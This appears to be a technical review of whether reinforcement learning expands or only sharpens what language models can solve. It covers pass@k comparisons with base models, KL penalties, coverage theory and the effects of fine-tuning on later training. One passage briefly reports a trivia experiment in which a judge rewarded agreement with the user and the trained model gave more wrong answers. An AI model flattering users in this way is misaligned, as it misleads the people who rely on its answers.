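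The 400 runs used no KL penalty. In separate runs with β = 1, the models needed about one and a half times as many successful groups. The closed form suggests a larger effect. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 can raise the odds of switching by a factor of at most 2.7. A switch with a probability of 0.43% would rise to about 1.2%, too little to count as learned. Either the penalty in these runs was weaker than the standard one, or only models that already switched fairly often learned to switch more often.

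### Skills shared between problems

In the runs where the switch was rare, models usually learned it for all nine tested rules (53 of 210 runs) or for none (138 runs). In the other 19 runs, they learned it for some of the rules. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on other rules had taught it the general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

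Estimates of coverage therefore have to count skills as well as responses. If the model could learn each rule only from successes on that rule, 35 successful groups would leave about four per rule, for which the fitted curve gives a chance of only about 2%. Estimating pass@k on the untried rule alone would have suggested that the model could not learn it through training.

Such transfer is more likely in the puzzle world because all its rules have the same structure, with one usual tool and one alternative. In ordinary text, prompts that look similar may require different skills, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues offer no way to tell before training which successes should be counted together.

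## Tests from 2025 and 2026: do trained models solve what base models cannot?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing responses more likely, a base model should catch up with its trained version given enough attempts. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by comparing the two models' pass@k at large k. Most tests use mathematics, code or factual questions because a program or another model can check thousands of responses to each problem.

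### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues began the dispute in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They took models that other groups had trained on mathematics problems, mostly with GRPO, and compared them with their Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts, and the pattern was the same for code and for problems with pictures.

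The curves can cross because training may help with some problems and hurt with others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%, but the average chance of at least one success in 128 attempts falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model almost never solves the second problem.

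Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms, all without a KL penalty. They tested the resulting models on 821 held-out olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and on 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Range over the six algorithms | 23.8–28.1% | 67.0–69.7% | 73.5–75.6% | 96.4–97.4% |
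| GRPO, trained three times as long | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

At k = 256, the six trained models were about level with the base model on Omni-MATH and slightly ahead of it on MATH500. The base model was clearly ahead of only the model trained the longest. These runs are good evidence that training added little coverage, but they don't show that training always reduces it.

The lists of solved problems are more direct evidence. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its base model solved the same 19 and four others. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20 and the base model solved 23. The base model missed only one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

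Yue and colleagues go further and claim that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained model. Their evidence is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions perplexities as low as those of its own more likely responses. But perplexity is a poor test of whether a base model would find a solution, because it averages over the whole text. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model gives a one-in-a-million probability, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

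### Problems gained and problems lost

The best-known opposing claim came from ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. They argued that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, especially outside the domains where base models are already strong.

ProRL uses GRPO with a KL penalty, but it periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. These resets weaken the penalty. If each stage reached its optimum for the same reward, it would multiply the current probabilities by exp(r/β), up to rescaling, so two stages at β = 0.1 would give the same policy as one stage at β = 0.05. In the earlier example of a response with a probability of one in a million, the policy would produce that response 2% of the time after one stage at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time after two.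 With enough resets, the objective sets no fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original model.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL and several other trained models with far more attempts than Yue and colleagues had used. Four members of Wu and Xuan's team had also worked on ProRL. The team allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at most other problems, then counted the problems each model solved at least once.

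| Trained model | Both models solved | Only the trained model solved | Only the base model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

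Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of the gains and losses must be due to chance. If a model averages one success per set of attempts at a problem, it has a 37% chance of getting none in a given set, so even two identical models would differ on some of these problems. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. It could easily explain the 16 gains and 23 losses for Phi4-Reason-Plus, but not the 48 gains and 175 losses for ProRL-1.5B-v2.

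The 48 gains also don't prove that the base model cannot solve those problems. After 8,192 failures, a model's success probability could still be as high as 0.04%, and after 2,048 failures it could be as high as 0.15%. At those rates, a long training run may well sample a correct solution several times.

These totals leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and exercises on which ProRL had trained, and where its gains are clearest. Wu and colleagues plot results for 15 of its tasks. On nine, both models solve every problem given enough attempts. On a hard version of graph colouring, for example, ProRL solves 96% of the puzzles with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reach 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL stays ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. On the remaining three, the base model overtakes it. In counting the legs of a group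 of animals, ProRL improves from 28% with one attempt to 30% with 1,024, while the base model improves from 4% to 40%.

Part of ProRL's advantage on these puzzles comes from formatting, because the base model often wrote a correct answer in a form that the checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more lenient, so their comparison is fairer to the base model than the original ProRL scores.

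The base model was also unusually strong for its size because its developers had already fine-tuned it on solutions written by a much larger model. It solved about three quarters of the problems in the table, which left few easy problems unsolved.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k for mathematics usually depends only on the final answer, so a model can get credit for a guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing could help a base model catch up with a trained model without sound reasoning.

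Yue and colleagues checked whether the models had guessed their correct answers by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had a sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that looked easy to guess, the base model had a sound solution to five of six (leaving out an ambiguous case), and the trained model to four of six. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model relied on guesses more than the trained one.

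Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@k. It counts a response only if the answer is right and another language model approves the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

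Wen and colleagues also explain why training that checks only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's responses reason soundly, and 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 20% of the faulty ones. The average reward is 0.41. Sound responses score 0.49 above it on average and faulty ones 0.21 below it, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely. The argument assumes that each group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't cover problems on which every attempt fails, which are the ones that matter for whether a model can surpass its base model.

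CoT-Pass@k is only as reliable as the model that judges the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the judge that Wen and colleagues had used, along with two others, on 720 correct solutions. They changed one number in the middle of each solution and left the final answer alone. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. The other two judges accepted 93% and 98%, with or without the change.

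The judges might still catch some guesses, because a guess with invented reasoning is a bigger fault than one wrong number in an otherwise sound solution. Taşaltı and colleagues found that CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points lower than pass@k for Qwen2.5, the family that Wen and colleagues had tested, but only 4.1 points lower for newer models. The judge must therefore be rejecting something in the older models' solutions, but since it misses errors in the steps, the gap isn't reliable evidence of how often those models guess.

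Code is a better test because a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with trained models on code too. Wu and colleagues gave each model 2,048 attempts at each of 323 LiveCodeBench problems. The base model solved 21 problems that ProRL-1.5B-v1 did not, and ProRL solved 10 that the base model did not. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though they may explain some of the results in mathematics.

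The limit on response length is another possible source of error. Taşaltı and colleagues found that raising it could increase pass@64 by more than 50 points, since a model that runs out of tokens gives no answer. DAPO training made responses more than three times as long in one comparison by Wu and colleagues, while ProRL made them shorter. The same limit can therefore affect a base model and its trained version differently.

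### Search agents and comparisons at small k

*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks AI Research, uses reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The training covered two kinds of task: finding an entity that meets several conditions and writing reports from biomedical papers. Performance also improved on four kinds of search task that were not part of the training. The Databricks team argues that its training does more than sharpen the base model.

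Improvement on other kinds of task is evidence of a general search skill, but not of a skill that the base model lacked. Comparing pass@k at small k would not show that the base model lacked the skill either, even if the trained model solved more with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. Suppose training raises the success rate on a question from 1% to 50%. The trained model then has a 75% chance of solving it within two attempts, while the base model has a 15% chance within sixteen. Yet the base model would almost always solve it within 1,000 attempts. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%, so a test at k = 16 can't distinguish a rare solution from an impossible one.

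### Recalling facts

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions immediately, without searching or writing out intermediate steps. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, using a larger language model to judge whether each answer was correct. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training data, so the training could not have taught the models the answers.

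On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%, while offline DPO reached only 30.5%. A model with 72 billion parameters also improved, from 34.6% to 49.6%.

The trained models often did as well with one or two attempts as the original models had with 16 or 32. The gap narrowed with more attempts, and with 256 the original models could usually produce the facts that training had made easy to recall. This is strong evidence for sharpening. Lucky guesses are less of a concern than in mathematics, since most of the answers are names or other specific facts.

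The chance that training corrected a wrong answer depended on how often the original model had produced the right one. Yang and colleagues took questions that the original model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and sampled 128 answers to each. When 9 to 16 of the samples were right, training corrected the model's answer on about 52% of the questions. When none were right, it did so on 6% to 13%.

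Questions that went unsolved in 128 attempts were the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. A correct answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 53% chance of not appearing in 128 attempts, but it is likely to appear in a training run that returns to the question many times. When it appears, GRPO gives it a large advantage because nearly all the other answers are wrong.

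Training helped very little on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, where the original models scored between 3.6% and 5.4%. One would expect this if the models had never learned most of these facts.

### Rewards for partial progress

Most of the training runs described so far rewarded a response only if its answer was right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) compared such sparse rewards with dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress. In one task, the model had to write a particular film quotation, and the dense reward was higher when fewer letters had to be changed to match the exact text. In the other, it had to solve a single AIME problem, and a larger model checked the solution for five intermediate steps, each worth part of the reward.

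The table shows how often each model succeeded.

| Model and task | Before training | After sparse rewards | After dense rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same model, fine-tuned to avoid the answer | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

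Clay and colleagues conclude, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that dense rewards can teach behaviours that the base model almost never shows, but their results don't support so strong a claim. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the quotation about once in 200 attempts before training, so its pass@1,024 was already over 99%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the AIME problem once in 26 attempts. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, both behaviours were within the base model's reach. When the model had no successes in 10,000 attempts, dense rewards failed as well.

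The experiment does show that dense rewards can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The KL penalty in the objective can't explain why sparse rewards did worse. At the same β, the optimal policy for the sparse reward writes the exact quotation at least as often as the optimal policy for the dense reward, because the sparse reward gives nothing for near misses. The sparse runs must therefore have stopped short of their optimum, probably because they sampled too few successes.

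Dense rewards also give the algorithm information it would not normally have. The edit distance depends on the exact text the model is supposed to write, and the five steps came from a known solution to one problem. Nobody could write such a checklist for an unsolved problem. Even with dense rewards, the model that had learned to avoid the AIME answer never gave it. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most it could earn without the right answer.

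### Combining known skills

A model may be able to perform every step of a solution and still almost never get them all right in one attempt. If each of 20 steps goes right half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a million attempts. A five-step problem with the same success rate per step is solved 3% of the time, which is frequent enough for GRPO to learn from. If training on five-step problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, and the improvement carries over to longer problems, the model will solve 20-step problems 12% of the time.

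Comparing the two models on the longer problems would show expansion, because the base model has less than a 1% chance of solving any given one in 8,192 attempts. But training has only made the individual steps more reliable, so the change that counts as expansion on whole problems is sharpening when measured step by step.

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that this may explain ProRL's lasting lead on some puzzles. To colour a graph, for example, a model must make many local choices that fit together. Better formatting is another possible explanation. Clay and colleagues report that dense rewards led their model to combine partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one they had written. But the base model could already solve that problem, so this isn't evidence that combining steps let the model solve a new one.

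In the puzzle-world experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a model learned from successes on some rules to switch tools on another. This is better evidence that a skill can transfer, but the model applied one general skill to a new case rather than combining several. A proper test of combination would measure how often the base model performs each skill, and then whether training on the individual skills, or on short combinations, makes longer combinations possible.

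### Human preferences and AI judges

None of these studies trains on human preferences, so they provide no direct evidence on whether RLHF can produce responses beyond a base model's reach. *Beyond Reasoning* uses a language model as a judge, but only to decide whether an answer is factually correct. On 200 sampled answers, the judge never accepted one that human annotators had rejected. This makes it much closer to an automatic checker than to a labeller choosing between two essays. The graders in *KARL* also compare answers with reference material.

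The trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues is closer to preference training, because its judge rewarded agreement with the user. The increase in wrong answers is a harmful case of sharpening, but the model had only two answers to choose from, so there was no other answer for it to find.

The share of comparisons that a trained model wins is the usual measure of success in RLHF, but it gives little information about coverage. Suppose people rank all responses on a single scale, without ties or mistakes. The best of N responses from the base model then beats another response from the same model with probability N/(N + 1). A trained model that wins 95% of its comparisons with the base model therefore does no better than the best of 19 base responses. To match the best of 1,000, it would have to win 99.9%. Real labellers disagree too often for anyone to measure such a rate.

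A better test would compare the trained model's responses with the best of many responses from the base model. People would have to read all of them to find the best one. A reward model could choose instead, but it might overlook an unusual response that people would have liked. The trained model could also win nearly all comparisons by making every response slightly better, even if the base model could have produced each one.

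### What would count as new

Yue and colleagues and their critics partly disagree about what counts as new. If new text counts, then almost every long response is new. At a perplexity of 1.2, a 1,000-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹, so a model will almost certainly never write the same one twice. But the base model also gives that response a positive probability, so new text can't distinguish sharpening from expansion.

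Solved problems are a more useful unit, but whether a solved problem counts as new depends on k. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts will usually count as unsolved at k = 256 and as solved at k = 100,000. Reporting how many attempts the base model needs is more informative. If training reduces that number from 10,000 to two, users benefit greatly, even if the base model could have solved the problem eventually. If the base model would need 10²⁰ attempts, its ability to solve the problem is irrelevant in practice.

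A new skill should help with problems that were not in the training data, but such transfer does not prove that the skill is new. The models in *Beyond Reasoning* became better at answering questions they had not trained on, although they probably learned few new facts. To show that training created a skill, researchers would also have to show that the base model rarely uses it on any problem, even easy ones. The studies above mostly count solved problems and do not measure this.

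The same difficulty applies to original research by frontier systems. A proof that no mathematician had found would not show that reinforcement learning had created the ability to find it. The ability might come from pretraining, or from running the system many times and checking the results. With a reliable proof checker, a developer could find even a proof that the system produces once in a million attempts, without any reinforcement learning.

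To tell these explanations apart, the developer would have to publish how often the base model succeeds with the same tools, response length and number of attempts. It would also have to say which model it counts as the base, since a company may train a model on solutions from its earlier systems before reinforcement learning begins. Estimating a very low success rate requires many attempts, which would be expensive when each one takes hours or days.

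## Where coverage comes from: pretraining and supervised demonstrations

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning determine how likely a base model is to produce a good response, so a developer can improve coverage before reinforcement learning begins. Both train the model to predict each next token in the training text by minimising the log loss (cross-entropy), the average negative log-probability the model assigns to that text. *The Coverage Principle* analyses when this produces good coverage.

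### The coverage profile

Let π_D be the distribution of the training data and π̂ the trained model. The coverage profile at scale N is

Cov_N = probability that π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, over prompts and responses drawn from the data

This is the share of the data to which the model gives a probability at least N times too low, so lower values are better. A few extreme cases can dominate C_ref or C_base, but not this share. In the earlier example of 100 prompts, the base model answers 99 optimally half the time and the last one only once in a million draws. C_base is about 10,000, but if each prompt has one optimal response and the data contain only those responses, Cov_100 is only 0.01.

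The scale N corresponds to a sampling budget. *The Coverage Principle* proves that best-of-N sampling with a number of draws proportional to N falls short of the data's average reward by roughly Cov_N, and that in the worst case it can't do better.

### Why a lower log loss can mean worse coverage

A model's log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by KL(π_D ‖ π̂), which is the average logarithm of the ratio in the definition above. The coverage profile measures how often that ratio is very large, which may not be clear from the average.

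Suppose every response in the data is correct. Model A gives these responses a total probability of 5% on every prompt. Model B copies the data exactly on 90% of prompts, but on the rest it gives the correct responses a total probability of one in a million. The KL divergence from the data is 3.0 for A and 1.4 for B, so B has the lower log loss. B also solves more prompts with a single attempt, but with 100 attempts per prompt, A solves 99.4% of the prompts and B still solves only 90%. Similarly, in experiments with a graph-navigation task, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

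A small divergence does guarantee some coverage, because

Cov_N ≤ KL(π_D ‖ π̂) / log(N/e)

For model B and N = 1,000,000, this gives 11%, close to the true 10%. But to guarantee an uncovered share of at most 1% from a divergence of 1.4, N would have to be about 10⁶⁰. The divergence can also grow with response length. For one simple class of models trained on n examples, *The Coverage Principle* proves that the divergence can be at least H/(4n), where H is the response length in tokens. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.25 for responses of 1,000 tokens and 2.5 for responses of 10,000.

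The divergence can even be infinite when coverage is good. Suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the data distribution and the developer has 500 examples. The response has a 61% chance of appearing in none of them. If it doesn't appear, a model that exactly matches the observed frequencies gives it zero probability. This makes the divergence infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of the distribution.

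### How next-token training produces coverage

The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* shows that the model that fits the training data best can't make many responses far less likely than π_D does. Each training response that it makes 1,000 times less likely than π_D does lowers its total log-likelihood by at least 6.9 relative to π_D. The theorem assumes that π_D is among the candidate models, so the best-fitting model must make up for these losses by fitting other responses better than π_D does. The number of examples and the richness of the model class limit how much it can gain this way.

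The resulting bound on Cov_N has one part that shrinks as 1/log N and another that accounts for responses too rare to appear in the data. For models that are linear in d known features, the uncovered share is about d/n and depends only logarithmically on response length. For models with very many features, the bound depends on how many tokens are hard to predict from the text before them, which may be few even in a long answer.

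Real training takes many small gradient steps instead of finding the best fit directly. *The Coverage Principle* proves that, after one pass over T examples with responses of length H, plain stochastic gradient descent can leave an uncovered share of order H/(T · log N), so longer responses may need proportionally more examples. On some prompts the gradient grows with response length, which forces the developer to use a low learning rate, and the model then learns very slowly from prompts with small gradients.

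Dividing each step by roughly the size of its gradient removes this dependence on length. Updating the model after every token, both in training and while it generates a response, and resetting it before the next prompt also removes the dependence. If the data come from a teacher model, a third remedy is to ignore the rest of a response once the student's accumulated divergence from the teacher passes log N. The proofs for all three cover only linear models.

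A fourth proposal helps a developer choose among saved checkpoints. The developer can't compute the coverage profile directly because π_D is unknown, so they compare every pair of checkpoints on held-out data instead. For each checkpoint, they count how often each of the others gives a response at least N times the probability that it does. They then choose the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this method picked better checkpoints for repeated sampling than log loss did.

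### From the data to the optimal policy

Covering the data helps only if the data contain good responses. Density ratios multiply along the chain from the model to the data and from the data to the optimal policy:

π*/π̂ = (π*/π_D) × (π_D/π̂)

Suppose 10% of the responses in the data are right, and the model produces 1% of the data at least 100 times less often than it should. In the worst case, that 1% consists entirely of right responses, which is a tenth of all the right ones. The model should still produce one of the others in about 1,000 draws. If only one response in a million is right, the uncovered 1% could include every right response, so there is no guarantee that sampling will find one. Good coverage of pretraining data as a whole is therefore weak evidence that the model covers a rare behaviour.

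The theory also assumes that pretraining and post-training use the same distribution of prompts. It measures coverage over whole texts, which is stricter than necessary when only the final answer matters. *The Coverage Principle* shows that best-of-N sampling needs coverage, but leaves open the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning.

### Demonstrations before preference learning

A developer can make a rare behaviour more likely by fine-tuning on demonstrations of it. Suppose this raises the probability of a good response from one in a million to one in a hundred. The expected number of draws needed to see it then falls from a million to a hundred. If its reward is 1 higher than that of every other response, the optimal penalised policy produces it at least half the time when β is below about 0.22, compared with about 0.07 before fine-tuning. At β = 0.1, its probability under the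 optimal policy rises from 2% to 99.6%.

The change in β requires the fine-tuned model to also serve as the reference model. If the developer samples from the fine-tuned model but still penalises distance from the pretrained one, the developer needs fewer samples, but the threshold stays at 0.07.

Demonstrations replace a search that might otherwise take a million draws, but somebody has to be able to write them. They don't always have to show the whole behaviour. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems, so they knew what the training data contained. Most problems used one story setting. A small share used another, and these took only two arithmetic operations. The team then applied GRPO to problems in both settings with up to 20 operations.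 When the rarer setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to it. With 1%, they succeeded even on the longest problems, because the simple examples had supplied the parts that GRPO training needed.

In another experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. GRPO training improved pass@1 on these but not pass@128, which was already nearly perfect. The pretrained model sometimes solved harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, within 128 attempts. GRPO training on these harder problems raised pass@128 on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost always failed to solve.

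This is fairly good evidence that learning shorter combinations of skills can make longer ones possible. The grading required every step to be right, so lucky guesses can't explain the result. Still, a model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem could have a success rate of up to 2.3% on it.

The team also tried mid-training, which continues next-token training on problems close to those used later for reinforcement learning. At a fixed compute budget, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% worked better on longer ones.

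### Reinforcement learning with and without fine-tuning first

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved during pretraining. On the checkpoint saved after 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%. The 18% comes from a successful run, and some runs this early in pretraining failed with a different random seed.

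The team then fine-tuned the checkpoint on one written solution per question and ran GRPO on the same questions. GRPO raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. When they instead applied GRPO directly to the checkpoint, both measures rose. They conclude that the sharpening found in earlier studies comes from the fine-tuning stage, not from reinforcement learning.

Another possible explanation is that GRPO had less left to add because fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 a great deal. For checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, both procedures ended with about the same pass@32 and differed mainly in which stage produced the gain. An increase in pass@32 also doesn't show that the checkpoint lacked the solutions beforehand, because 32 attempts can easily miss a rare one. The KL penalty had little influence on these results, since its weight was only 0.001.

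When the demonstrations increased to about 23 solutions per question, fine-tuning alone beat direct GRPO at both pass@8 and pass@32. On the harder MATH problems, direct GRPO did worse than fine-tuning followed by GRPO, but adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining narrowed the gap. A model four times as large started with higher accuracy but gained no more from GRPO, so relevant data mattered more than model size.

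Fine-tuning also lowered scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct GRPO left them almost unchanged. When Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from fine-tuning and GRPO at every step, they preserved the general scores and got the highest pass@32 of any method with one solution per question, but a lower pass@1.

### How demonstrations can reduce coverage

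Log loss falls whenever a model makes a demonstration more likely, even one that was already likely. The added probability comes from other responses, some of which may be good. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that the resulting loss of diversity severely limits exploration in later reinforcement learning, and proposes a training term that keeps the choice of token more varied where several tokens would be acceptable.

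In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) estimated how fine-tuning changed a model's chance of solving mathematics and coding problems within 16 attempts. They used problems where the base model's chance was between 5% and 95%. In 11 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, the total losses exceeded the total gains. The measure leaves out problems that the base model hardly ever solved, where demonstrations could add the most.

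Their method, TailSFT, records the loss on each demonstration before training. In each batch, it skips the demonstrations whose loss has fallen the most since then and trains on the rest. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of the 18 combinations, with mixed effects on pass@1. After GRPO, the models that started from TailSFT had a higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. The table shows the largest of these gains, on the programming benchmark MBPP+.

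| Fine-tuning method | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@16 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.0% | 69.6% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| TailSFT | 51.4% | 73.5% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

GRPO raised pass@1 towards pass@16, which hardly changed, so the coverage left by fine-tuning acted almost as a ceiling. But in mathematics, GRPO raised pass@16 on the hardest MATH problems by about 17 points with either method.

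*PriFT* (2026) also reports that a fine-tuning method called DFT produced a more accurate model than standard fine-tuning, but that reinforcement learning then improved the DFT model less, especially at pass@16.

The choice of demonstrations also matters. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, selected two equally large sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with very different sequences of reasoning steps and the other with similar ones. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each set and gave both models the same GRPO training on puzzles. With eight attempts per puzzle, the model trained on varied solutions solved 1,133 puzzles that the other missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. On types of puzzle that had not appeared in fine-tuning, its pass@8 was 16.9 points higher. The comparison exaggerates the benefit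 over ordinary practice, because the team chose the similar set from one narrow region of the pool.

Varied demonstrations may help by giving GRPO more groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, no group provides a training signal. If it solves every prompt half the time, its average accuracy is the same, but 99% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. In a test before GRPO, 35 of 64 mathematics prompts produced mixed results with varied demonstrations and 30 did with similar ones, a difference too small to establish this explanation.

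All these experiments use checked answers, so they don't show how much a loss of diversity costs when the reward comes from human preferences.

### Several reference models

A developer who has both a pretrained and a fine-tuned model could use both as references, so that each covers what the other misses. The resulting coverage depends on which type of KL penalty the developer uses. Separate reverse KL penalties are equivalent to a single penalty whose reference is the models' rescaled geometric mean, which gives a response zero probability if any one of the models does. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that a sum of forward KL divergences leads instead to the arithmetic mean, which gives a response zero probability only if all of the models do.

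In the table, the good response has a reward 1 higher than every other response. We apply the ordinary reverse KL penalty with each reference in turn, and assume that the two models otherwise agree, so rescaling hardly matters.

| Reference | Probability of the response | β at which its optimal probability is one half |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 1 in 100 | 0.22 |
| Pretrained model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07 |
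| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 200 | 0.19 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 10,000 | 0.11 |

If the pretrained model's probability fell to one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean would stay at one in 200, but the geometric mean would fall to one in ten million.

A developer can average the models first and then apply the usual reverse KL penalty to the result, which is the setup assumed in the table. With two equally weighted models, the average gives every response at least half the probability that either model does. Replacing one model with the average therefore at most doubles any density ratio and adds at most 0.69β to the penalty. To sample from the average, the developer can pick one of the models at random and generate the whole response with it.

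Switching to the forward KL penalty may require more labels. The paper's bounds on the number of labels grow as 1/ε for the reverse penalty and as 1/ε² for the forward penalty, but the paper does not prove that the forward penalty needs that many.

The geometric mean of two models' distributions can be the better choice when one model rarely writes something harmful that the other writes often. It keeps such responses fairly rare, while the equally weighted arithmetic mean makes them at least half as likely as they are under the model that writes them often.

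## Losing and keeping coverage during training

Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the responses, so a model that starts with good coverage can lose it during training. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues proved that this can happen even if the base model writes the best response one time in six and a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the base model. They call this loss coverage collapse, and it can happen while the average reward is still rising.

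### How REINFORCE loses the best response

The proof concerns REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 on which PPO and GRPO build. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each response more likely, in proportion to its reward. On average, this adjustment follows the gradient of the expected reward:

∇J(π) = average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), over responses from π

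With a KL penalty, r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)] takes the place of the reward.

The example has a single prompt. It depends on a tolerance ε of at most 1/64.

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| Bad (at least 1/ε different ones) | 0 | 1/2 in total |

C_base is 6, and 17 draws from the base model have a 95% chance of including the best response. The policy keeps a separate score for each response and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Huang and colleagues also use exact gradients, as if each batch were infinitely large. Neither interference between responses nor bad luck in sampling can therefore explain the failure, which happens in four steps.

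1. REINFORCE changes a response's score in proportion to its probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. The best response and the runner-up are almost equally far above the average, but the runner-up is twice as likely, so its score rises about twice as fast.
2. As the runner-up becomes more likely, its score rises faster still, and it takes nearly all the probability that the bad responses lose.
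3. The average reward approaches 1 − 3ε. The best response is now only slightly better than average and also very unlikely, so its score hardly changes.
4. The policy cannot get within ε of the highest possible reward until the best response is at least as likely as the runner-up, which takes a very long time.

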